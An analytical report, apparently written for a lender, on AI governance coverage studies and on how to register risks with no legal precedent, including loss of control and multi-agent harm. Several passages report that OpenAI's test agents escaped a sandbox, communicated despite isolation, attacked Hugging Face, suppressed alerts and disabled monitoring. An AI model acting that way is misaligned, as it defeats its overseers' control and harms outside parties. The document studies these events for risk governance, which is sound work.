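A larger project uses a language model to classify documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosts the archive, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the AI Risk Repository, worked with CSET to sort the documents by the repository's 24 risk subdomains and by features such as economic sector.

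*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) introduced the pilot. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

Six documents may be enough to reject a poor model, but they are too few to test how well the chosen model recognises rare risks. In a later set of 684 American federal documents, the model flagged risks from interactions between agents in only nine. A random sample of six from that set would have had a 92% chance of including none of the nine, which would have left the pilot's reviewers with no example of such a risk to check.

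By spring 2026, the map covered more than 1,000 documents. The newsletter article *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026) reports that the team replaced its five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. The scale for risks works as follows, with invented examples for R2 (hostile instructions hidden in documents).

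| Score | Meaning | Example for R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | The document does not mention the risk | A bill on AI training for civil servants |
| 2: minimal | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | A bill that notes that attackers can manipulate AI systems |
| 3: good | Specific measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more | A bill that requires firms to test their systems with hidden commands, and sets out how |

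A document has to address the risk itself to score 2 or 3. For example, a law that sets up an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how such a board might fail.

On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current dashboard, the risks that the most documents cover are system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, the centralisation of power and environmental harm. The team suggests one possible reason is that older regulatory topics have more legal and technical tools available.

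These rankings mainly describe American policy, because most of the documents come from the United States. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also says a systematic validation study is still under way and that the team relies on spot checks in the meantime.

### Breadth and depth

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results so far. It analyzes 684 federal documents from the map whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It measures coverage by breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that reach a score of 3.

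For example, 332 of the 684 documents mention the security of AI systems, so the topic's breadth is 332 ÷ 684 = 48.5%. Of these, 73 describe specific measures in detail, so its depth is 73 ÷ 332 = 22.0%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all documents with detailed measures, 10.7%. Breadth alone could therefore give the impression that half of federal AI policy explains how to secure AI systems.

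The table matches the lender's entries with the nearest risks in the study by Hung and colleagues. Only the counts come from that study. American federal documents do not generally bind a European lender.

| Lender's entry | Nearest risk in the study | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
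| R2 | System security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| R3 | Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| R4 | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| R4, filed differently | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| R5 | Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| None | AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

Documents mention discrimination less often than security or privacy, but are more likely to give details when they do. For every risk in the study, fewer than half of the documents that mention it set out detailed measures. The share is highest for exposure to toxic content, at 44.7% (17 of 38 documents). None of the 16 documents that mention the devaluation of human work sets out detailed measures.

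R4 has two rows because the lender could reasonably file it in either category. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may be pursuing the wrong goal or may just be unreliable. The choice changes the number of relevant documents from 38 to 261, although the agent's behaviour is the same. The lender should also check neighbouring categories before calling an entry poorly covered.

Depth is unreliable when few documents mention a risk. If one more of the nine documents that mention multi-agent risks (R5) had set out detailed measures, the depth for R5 would have doubled to 22.2%, slightly above that for system security. Hung and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such figures and mark every risk that 34 or fewer documents mention.

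The counts for two other risks are also in doubt. An appendix to the paper swaps the descriptions of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". If this is only a printing error, 160 documents mention fraud and 112 mention cyberattacks and weapons. If the model received the swapped descriptions, the two counts might be reversed. This matters to the lender because fraud is the main consequence of R2.

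### Comparison with experts' ratings

A low count is more worrying if the risk is serious, so Hung and colleagues compared the documents with an expert survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A group of 272 international experts answered questions about the 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw the other experts' answers, and could then revise their own. Among other things, they rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk, from 1 to 5.

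The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention the sector, 36 of them in detail. The experts considered public administration less vulnerable than other sectors to most risks, but 392 documents mention it, 269 of them in detail.

To turn this contrast into a number, Hung and colleagues first convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

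gap = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector

The experts rated finance at 5 for fraud, which is rescaled to 1. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Hung and colleagues combine each sector's 24 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. Finance has the largest result of the 14 sectors, even when the calculation excludes AI welfare, which no document mentions.

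The formula is useful for ranking sectors but not for judging how much regulation is missing. The gap for fraud would reach zero only if every federal document on AI fraud mentioned banks or insurers, even documents about fake political calls or exam cheating. Hung and colleagues accept that the formula makes most gaps positive, and they do not treat full coverage as a goal.

They also calculate a version that includes depth. It replaces the sector's share with the square root of that share multiplied by an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. Suppose a quarter of the documents on fraud and finance gave detailed measures. Depth would be 0.25 and adjusted depth 0.325, so coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.325), or about 0.25. The gap would shrink from 0.80 to about 0.75, even though three-quarters of the documents gave no details. A smaller gap in the second version therefore doesn't mean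 the rules are better, and the two versions need to be interpreted separately. Finance and health care have the largest gaps in the version that includes depth.

The finance result has a more basic weakness, which is that AGORA usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being written for it, and banks are subject to many of these. In the United States, for instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in lending since 1974, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. The lender's position in Europe is similar, since the GDPR and bans on discrimination already apply to R1. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that AI may bring risks to finance that general rules do not fully address. They may be right, but their count cannot show this because it omits those rules.

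The ratings have limits too. Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' severity estimates as beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and the same caution applies to their vulnerability ratings. International experts gave the ratings, but the documents all come from one government. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings for AI welfare reflected uncertainty about the question.

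### A matrix of 21 instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an April forum post by Franklin (2026), covers a smaller sample but includes enforcement in the score. Franklin chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the international Bletchley Declaration and several developers' safety frameworks, and scored each against 29 risks in eight groups. An instrument gets 0 if it does not address the risk, 1 if it only mentions the risk, 2 if it contains specific provisions or recommendations, and 3 if enforcement backs those provisions.

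The average over all 609 combinations is 0.64 out of 3. Alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems do what people intend, has the highest average of the eight groups, at 1.04. Economic and systemic risks have the lowest, at 0.30.

Developers' frameworks score higher than the EU AI Act on technical safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each score 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the Act. On security and conflict, these two frameworks also score 2.3, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2.0, and the Act 0.5. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and DeepMind's framework 0.0. Franklin concludes that developers write detailed rules where safety also serves their business, and leave out problems they contribute to, such as job losses and market concentration.

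The pattern is plausible, but the explanation needs more evidence. Developers wrote these frameworks to address severe dangers from their most capable models, so a low score on employment is unsurprising whatever their motives. The result shows that having a detailed framework doesn't mean a company has addressed AI risks in general.

The scores are one author's judgement, and they appear inconsistent. Franklin says that no corporate instrument scores 3 on any individual risk. If a group's score is the average of its risks' scores, Anthropic and DeepMind could not have the group scores above 2.0 that Franklin reports. Either some individual scores are 3 or the group scores are not simple averages. Franklin invites corrections and publishes the individual scores with excerpts and reasons, so a careful reader could check which explanation is right.

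The post also doesn't give version numbers for the developers' frameworks, which matters most for Anthropic. Two months before the post appeared, the company replaced its pledge to pause. If Franklin scored version 2.2, the score of 2.3 partly reflects a commitment that Anthropic had already withdrawn. The published excerpts should show which version Franklin used. Several of the scores may be out of date in any case, because Google has since revised its framework and the Digital Omnibus has amended the EU AI Act.

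The choice of documents also affects which risks seem neglected. Alignment and control ranks first in Franklin's matrix, but only 5.6% of the federal documents mention AI that pursues conflicting goals. Franklin chose prominent instruments relevant to the most advanced AI, where this danger is a central topic. The federal collection also contains bills on farming, weather and government purchasing, where it has little relevance.

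The studies agree more closely on economic harm, which gets little coverage in all three. It has the lowest average in Franklin's matrix, few federal documents discuss inequality or the value of human work, and none of the company policies in AIR 2024 addressed harm to workers. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single score, but it applies only to AI policy, because none of the three studies was designed to count general employment law or unemployment insurance.

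### Bills, short clauses and coding errors

A high count can also overstate protection, because the federal collection mixes proposals with enacted laws. For AGORA as a whole, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that 43% of the documents it classifies as binding in form are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals. The newsletter's figures for the April update differ slightly, at 44% enacted and 43% defunct.

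Counting only enacted documents can considerably reduce the measured coverage of R1. Of the 684 federal documents, 87 mention discrimination and 37 set out detailed measures. If 43% of those 37 were enacted, that would leave about 16, and some of these might apply only to government agencies. A bill may also take a long time to become law. Hung and colleagues mention one that took 664 days.

That bill also shows why counting documents can mislead. The collection includes only one section of it, which deals with a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic. That section counts as one document, the same as a major executive order, so the lender should not treat the 332 documents as 332 rules of similar importance. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* makes the related criticism that other policy indexes track the volume of government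 activity but not how well it works.

Depth measures how much detail a text gives, so it does not solve this problem. A one-sentence law that forbids lenders to use discriminatory software would probably score 2, although a court could enforce it. A bill with three pages of testing procedures would score 3 even if the legislature rejected it. Article 10(3) of the AI Act will matter more to the lender than dozens of passing references to bias, but it would add only one document to the count.

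The language model also makes mistakes. In an older version of the dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model did not identify "governance failure" well enough for readers to rely on that risk's high ranking. It now says more generally that the model tends to overstate coverage where a text contains governance language. This directly affects the results of Hung and colleagues, who report governance failure in 267 documents, with detailed measures in 107, more than for any other risk. They instructed the model not to count general governance structures, which may have reduced the error. Until the team publishes a larger comparison with human reviewers, the lender should disregard the governance failure row.

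For rare risks, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly found a risk in 1% of the documents that do not mention it, about four of the 332 documents counted for system security would be mistakes, but so would about seven of the nine counted for multi-agent risks. The finding that no documents mention AI welfare is easier to believe, because a model that tends to find too many risks would be unlikely to miss every mention.

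The lender can use these studies to plan its search for duties, but not to rate how likely or severe a risk is. For R5, the lender's staff could read the nine documents and note whether each one is in force, whom it binds and what it requires. They would also have to check general financial law, which the archive mostly leaves out.

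## Risks with no legal or regulatory precedent

R5, the harm that arises only when many firms' agents interact, has had an empty column in each of the lender's mappings. None of the duties on the lender's list concerns it, and neither do the supplier's promises. A busy manager could easily conclude that R5 matters less than the other entries. The case against that conclusion is a short argument:

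1. To link a risk to a rule, a firm needs a text that identifies who must act (the addressee), when (the trigger), what they must do (the action) and how anyone can tell whether they have done it (the test).
2. For some risks, no text supplies all four parts.
3. The cells for those risks stay empty.
4. A firm that ranks its register by legal exposure puts the entries with empty cells last, however much harm they could do.

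### How far the argument holds

Requiring all four parts is too strict. A ban on discrimination specifies a result and leaves the action open, but the lender could still link it directly to R1. A duty to take reasonable care has a test, but a court applies it after the harm. All four parts are needed for rules that a firm can check itself against in advance, which are the rules the lender needs when it plans its controls. An "unmapped" risk is therefore one to which no checkable requirement applies, though a court could still hold the lender liable for it.

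An empty cell may also mean only that nobody searched, so the lender should record who looked, in which texts and when.

How the firm ranks its entries determines whether an empty cell leads to a low priority. Suppose the lender makes these rough estimates for one year.

| | R1: discriminatory decisions | R5: interaction of many firms' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 10% | 2% |
| Fines and damages if it happens | €1.5m | None identified |
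| Expected legal cost | €150,000 | €0 |
| People wrongly cut off from credit if it happens | 300 | 4,000 |
| Expected number of people | 30 | 80 |

R5 ranks below R1 by legal cost but above it by the number of people harmed. R5's legal cost of zero is a missing value, because the lender found no rule from which to estimate a fine. Ranking entries by harm to people avoids this problem but relies on a guess about those 4,000 people.

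Firms have some reason to prefer the legal ranking. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of harm spread across society and so have little incentive to prevent it. He adds that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Kolt wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and some of the gaps he found in the draft have since narrowed, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on the draft.

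### AI welfare: no text

None of the 684 American federal documents on AI mentions AI welfare, the concern that people might mistreat AI systems that are capable of being harmed. People disagree about whether this is a risk at all. If AI systems have no experiences or interests, nobody is harmed and no law is needed, so the lack of any mention doesn't prove that legislators have neglected something.

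Animal welfare law is the nearest analogy for protecting the welfare of AI systems, but it relies on evidence that is harder to get from a language model. A vet can look for injuries and signs of distress that animals share with people. A language model learned from human writing, so its statements about its own feelings are weak evidence either way.

The lender cannot describe an observation that would move AI welfare from a watch list to the main register, so under the lender's own rule, the entry doesn't belong on either. The supplier is better placed to keep the question open because it trains the model and can study it.

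### Loss of control: a text without a settled test

Loss of control over AI systems shows how a risk's legal status can change. The term is fairly new, but it now appears in California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice, and a bill from two US senators. SB 53 and the Code already place duties on large developers, but it remains unsettled which events count as loss of control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions of loss of control. The Code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wipes a company's database against instructions could meet the Code's definition but not the report's, because people can easily regain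 control.

The differences matter for R4. Suppose the loan agent pays out €15,000 without approval and staff switch it off within an hour. The table compares that event with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Text | What counts | Unauthorised payout | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal | Among other things, a system operates beyond its intended scope | Yes | Yes |
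| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably | Probably |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nobody has control or a clear way to regain it | No | No, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion |
| SB 53, for incident reports | Someone dies or is injured, or the harm is catastrophic | No | No |

The last cell is based on KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which also reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but need not tell the public.

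Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, nevertheless treated the attack as a loss-of-control case. He told Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and it caused real harm. His view is reasonable on a broad definition, so a firm that uses the phrase "loss of control" in a register needs to state whose definition it is using.

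To reduce the confusion, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes limited harm, a "bounded" loss of control causes great damage but people can still contain it, and a "strict" one ends in human extinction. A deviation becomes a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the work, argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations. On this scale, the unauthorised payout is a deviation, and the Hugging Face attack probably is too.

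The scale is based on little evidence. The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The smallest of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so none of them is an example of a deviation. The team also wanted to measure how hard each event would be to stop, but used the same economic estimate for this as for severity. A failure that nobody could stop would therefore get a low score for persistence if it did little economic damage. The three names are still useful in a register if staff judge damage and difficulty of recovery separately.

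### Gradual loss of control: harm below every threshold

A regulator that checks each AI incident separately against a threshold of death or injury could miss a pattern of smaller incidents. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor.

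Gradual loss of control is harder still to link to a legal duty, because there may be no incident. In Chin's scenario of mass job displacement, for example, each employer makes an ordinary business decision. Even in their taxonomy of loss of control, Stix and colleagues left such gradual disempowerment off the scale because its nature is uncertain.

This could happen on a small scale at the lender. Suppose it lets the agent pay out loans of up to €1,000 without staff approval and raises the limit by 20% every quarter. Its policy requires the board to approve any single increase above 25%. After two years the limit is about €4,300 (1,000 × 1.2⁸), and the board has never discussed it. The lender can prevent this by comparing each new limit with the last one the board approved, so that the second increase would need the board's approval.

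No similar baseline exists for society as a whole. Someone would have to choose what to measure, such as the share of decisions people can still reverse, and decide how much change is too much. Until then, the lender can record its own part of the trend under R4 and leave the wider risk on its watch list.

### Multi-agent harm: no single responsible party

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of many agents causing harm together. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to study the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents did things together that none could have done alone.

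The investigators acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they used AI agents, which are often unreliable, for much of the analysis. The evidence is still solid enough for a register to include the broad finding that a firm that tests one agent at a time may not learn how hundreds behave together.

The case is an imperfect precedent for R5, however. One company ran all the agents in that case, so investigators and prosecutors knew whom to approach. In R5, the agents belong to competing lenders, and nobody has the full set of records.

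Lawyers already expect disputes over how to divide blame among several firms. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the victim of an AI intrusion might sue the company that created the agent, the one that deployed it or the one whose systems it breached, and that these companies could also sue one another. Unlike that victim, who can point to one intrusion, an applicant harmed by R5 has only a refusal letter that looks like any other.

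### Agents: a category younger than the rule

Some legal texts specify who must comply and when, but their drafters had people in mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes unauthorised access to computers. Independent Tribune reports that the statute requires intent and that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. In August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act over Perplexity's shopping agents, but those agents were acting for human users.

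The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to a provision of the Act that requires only recklessness. It suggests that a company could face liability if it deliberately disabled an AI system's safeguards while leaving the system connected to outside networks. OpenAI had switched off its safety filters for the test that led to the attack, but it had also tried to cut the models off from the internet, except for an internal service that fetched software. A court might not consider that reckless.

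Legislators can shorten disputes over liability for harm from AI without writing a new law for every kind of agent. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) notes that California's Assembly Bill 316 limits the defences available in such cases.

Most technical standards for managing AI risk also predate general-purpose systems and cover AI with a narrow task, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A lender that follows a standard for credit-scoring models might test every score without checking which folders its agent can open. When the lender maps an old rule to an agent, it should note which part of the rule was written for a person or a simpler program.

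### Laws that never mention AI

The strongest objection to the argument is that negligence, product liability and competition law apply to AI without mentioning it. On this view, existing rules cover almost every risk, and the empty cells only show that the lender searched too narrowly.

Recent lawsuits support the objection. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. Neither was written for AI. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could exploit. The state could therefore sue under general law, although SB 53 apparently did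 not require a report.

Other officials have also relied on existing law. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

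No court has yet ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit also shows how poorly legal exposure measures danger. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for the company. The exposure might be far higher, because the court could count violations differently and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits. A register with a single figure for legal cost would omit that range.

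### Testing the objection on R5

Negligence is the most promising of the general laws for R5, because it requires reasonable care without listing precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for negligence on a 1932 American decision, *The T.J. Hooper*. A tugboat without a working radio receiver had lost its cargo. Most tugs had no receiver either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Common industry practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

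Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards already carry some legal force. A court could treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do, especially if the developer publicly promised to follow it. They go too far when they suggest that a company without a plan to halt dangerous development would be liable for any resulting damage. A claimant would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm, and a court may accept that another precaution was good enough.

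Under the tugboat case, the lender cannot defend itself over R5 merely by saying that no other lender watches for the risk. The next step is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Suppose five lenders serve a region, and a collapse in lending there would cost local people €10m. Each lender could spend €15,000 a year checking for sudden falls in approvals.

| | One lender monitors alone | All five monitor and report to the regulator |
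|---|---|---|
| Total yearly cost | €15,000 | €75,000 |
| Yearly chance of a collapse | Falls from 2% to 1.9% | Falls from 2% to 1% |
| Expected harm prevented | €10,000 | €100,000 |

Joint monitoring is worth its cost, but a lender monitoring alone would spend more than the value of the harm it prevented. Each of the five lenders could therefore argue that it took reasonable care. The tugboat analogy fails here because a radio helps a tug even if no other tug has one. If the regulator set up a reporting scheme, a lender would find it much harder to defend refusing to join.

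Causation is also hard to prove. If any four of the five lenders' agents would have been enough to cause the collapse, each lender can argue that the collapse would have happened without its own agent. Legal systems can deal with several sufficient causes, but the claimant must first find evidence of them in five companies' records. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants obtain documents about high-risk systems. Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned the proposal in 2025, leaving it unclear whether claimants will get that access.

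Courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how a system works. Anat Lior, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court may do so if a driverless car runs a red light. But R5 involves no comparable violation, since lenders are usually free to refuse a loan. In negligence cases, courts are also often reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses.

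The other two laws fit less well. Product liability generally covers defective products that injure someone or damage property, but in R5 every agent may work as designed, and the harm is lost access to credit. Competition law prohibits rivals from coordinating, but five programs that react separately to the same information are not necessarily coordinating. The law may even hinder the obvious remedy, because lenders that share detailed approval data with one another could be investigated, which is a good reason to send the data to the regulator instead.

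The objection therefore holds for the Hugging Face attack, where one company ran the tests and the state could identify a victim. For R5, general law gives the lender a reason to act and some idea of what a court might ask, but no requirement it can check its compliance against today. The entry should stay unmapped, with negligence recorded as a possible source of liability.

### Recording an unmapped risk

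An unmapped entry needs more text than the others, because no statute supplies the details. The lender's full entry for R5 might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Unmapped. The lawyers searched AI law, lending law and the supplier's commitments in November 2026 |
| Missing parts | Addressee: no lender controls the combined result. Test: no agreed measure of a harmful interaction |
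| Scenario | A large employer in a rural region cuts jobs. One lender's agent refuses more people there, and they apply elsewhere. Other agents treat the extra applications in credit files as a sign of risk and refuse them too. Local businesses lose customers, incomes fall, and the agents tighten again |
| People affected | Perhaps 4,000 residents and small businesses, including many who could have repaid |
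| Likelihood | 0.5% to 5% a year; staff guess, low confidence |
| Nearest analogy | EU rules on algorithmic trading, which require firms to keep controls against contributing to a disorderly market |
| Where it breaks | The rules cover financial instruments, not loans. An exchange can halt trading, but nobody can halt and restart lending across a region |
| Possible liability | Negligence, with serious problems of proof |
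| Owner | Head of retail credit; the chief risk officer reviews her decisions |
| Internal requirement | Before each model update, the head of retail credit has analysts rescore 1,000 past files with two recent applications added to each. If approvals fall by more than five percentage points, she limits the weight of that signal before release |
| Warning signs | Approvals in a region drop by 15 points in a month without a matching drop in incomes; more applicants arrive with several recent refusals; the regulator reports similar falls elsewhere |
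| Next review | 1 June 2027, or earlier after a warning sign, a relevant court ruling or new guidance from the financial regulator |

Ownership of R5 has passed from the chief risk officer to the head of retail credit. The chief risk officer held it because nobody seemed closer to it, but writing the scenario made it clear that the scenario depends on how the agent reads credit files, which the head of retail credit can change.

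The internal requirement has the four parts that no law supplies: an addressee, a trigger (a model update), an action and a test. It also addresses the feedback between lenders' agents that drives the scenario. If each agent cuts approvals by eight points for every ten-point fall elsewhere, an initial fall of five points grows to 25, because 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25. If every lender kept that response to four points, the total fall would be about eight points. A lender can limit only its own agent's response, so it should also propose the test to the regulator.

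*What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, guidance from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, recommends authorisation limits, logs and a way to reconstruct events after an incident. For R5, that means keeping the information the agent used for each refusal, so that the lender and the regulator can later trace how refusals spread. Stix and colleagues also advise organisations to check, before they deploy an agent, for failures that could cascade across connected systems, and the rescoring test is a modest version of that check.

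Warning thresholds need to suit the number of applications in each region. In a region where the lender receives 50 applications a month and usually approves 60%, chance alone would produce a 15-point drop in the approval rate in about 1.6% of months. With 20 such regions, the lender would get about four false alarms a year. If each region had 400 applications a month, it would almost never get one. The lender can combine small regions or wait for a second bad month, although waiting gives the problem time to spread.

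The lender sees only its own refusals, so outside information matters too. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. They discuss security at AI developers, but a similar duty for lenders would establish who must act on R5 and what they must do. If such a duty is adopted, the lender should link R5 to it, close the "unmapped" status and keep the old entry with its dates.

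### Whether speculative entries crowd out real ones

A register full of imagined disasters would take time away from risks that harm people now. Stix and colleagues worry that if people call every minor failure a loss of control, others may stop believing warnings. Most scenarios in their literature review were too vague for an estimate of damage, which suggests that a firm could easily fill a register with entries nobody can use.

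Excluding every speculative risk would also be a mistake because, as Kolt points out, people tend to overlook rare and severe events. The lender can require each unmapped entry to have a scenario, an owner with some power over the risk and a warning sign that staff can observe. R5 meets these conditions, but AI welfare does not for this lender.

Limiting effort also helps, so the lender might allow 20 hours a quarter for all unmapped entries combined. If R5 goes through two reviews with no warning sign or new evidence, it could return to the watch list. The lender should not apply that rule to a risk whose first warning sign would come too late to prevent the harm.

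### Whether written entries help the other side in court

Lawyers may object that a written entry proves the lender knew about a danger. The concern is justified. CBS News reports that California's attorney general cites nearly ten years of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also relies on the company's own disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings.

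Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce liability because they let a careful company show that it took care. Their best evidence comes from research on the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance documents can significantly reduce liability. AI companies may fare differently. A company that publishes its failures may still attract a lawsuit that a competitor avoids by staying silent. KQED notes that the lack of disclosures from other developers does not prove they had no similar incidents.

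Leaving a risk out of the register is not a reliable defence, because a claimant can argue from published research that the danger was foreseeable. The worst entry for the lender would be a serious rating for R5 followed by two years with no recorded decision. An entry that shows a test, its result and the head of retail credit's response is much easier to defend, even if the precaution failed.

The lender's lawyers can ask staff to separate facts from guesses and to give a reason whenever they reject a control. The lawyers can keep their legal advice in a separate file. After an incident, staff should add new information with a date and leave the earlier text unchanged. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack. A lender that had edited earlier entries in its register after similar harm would have to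 explain the changes.
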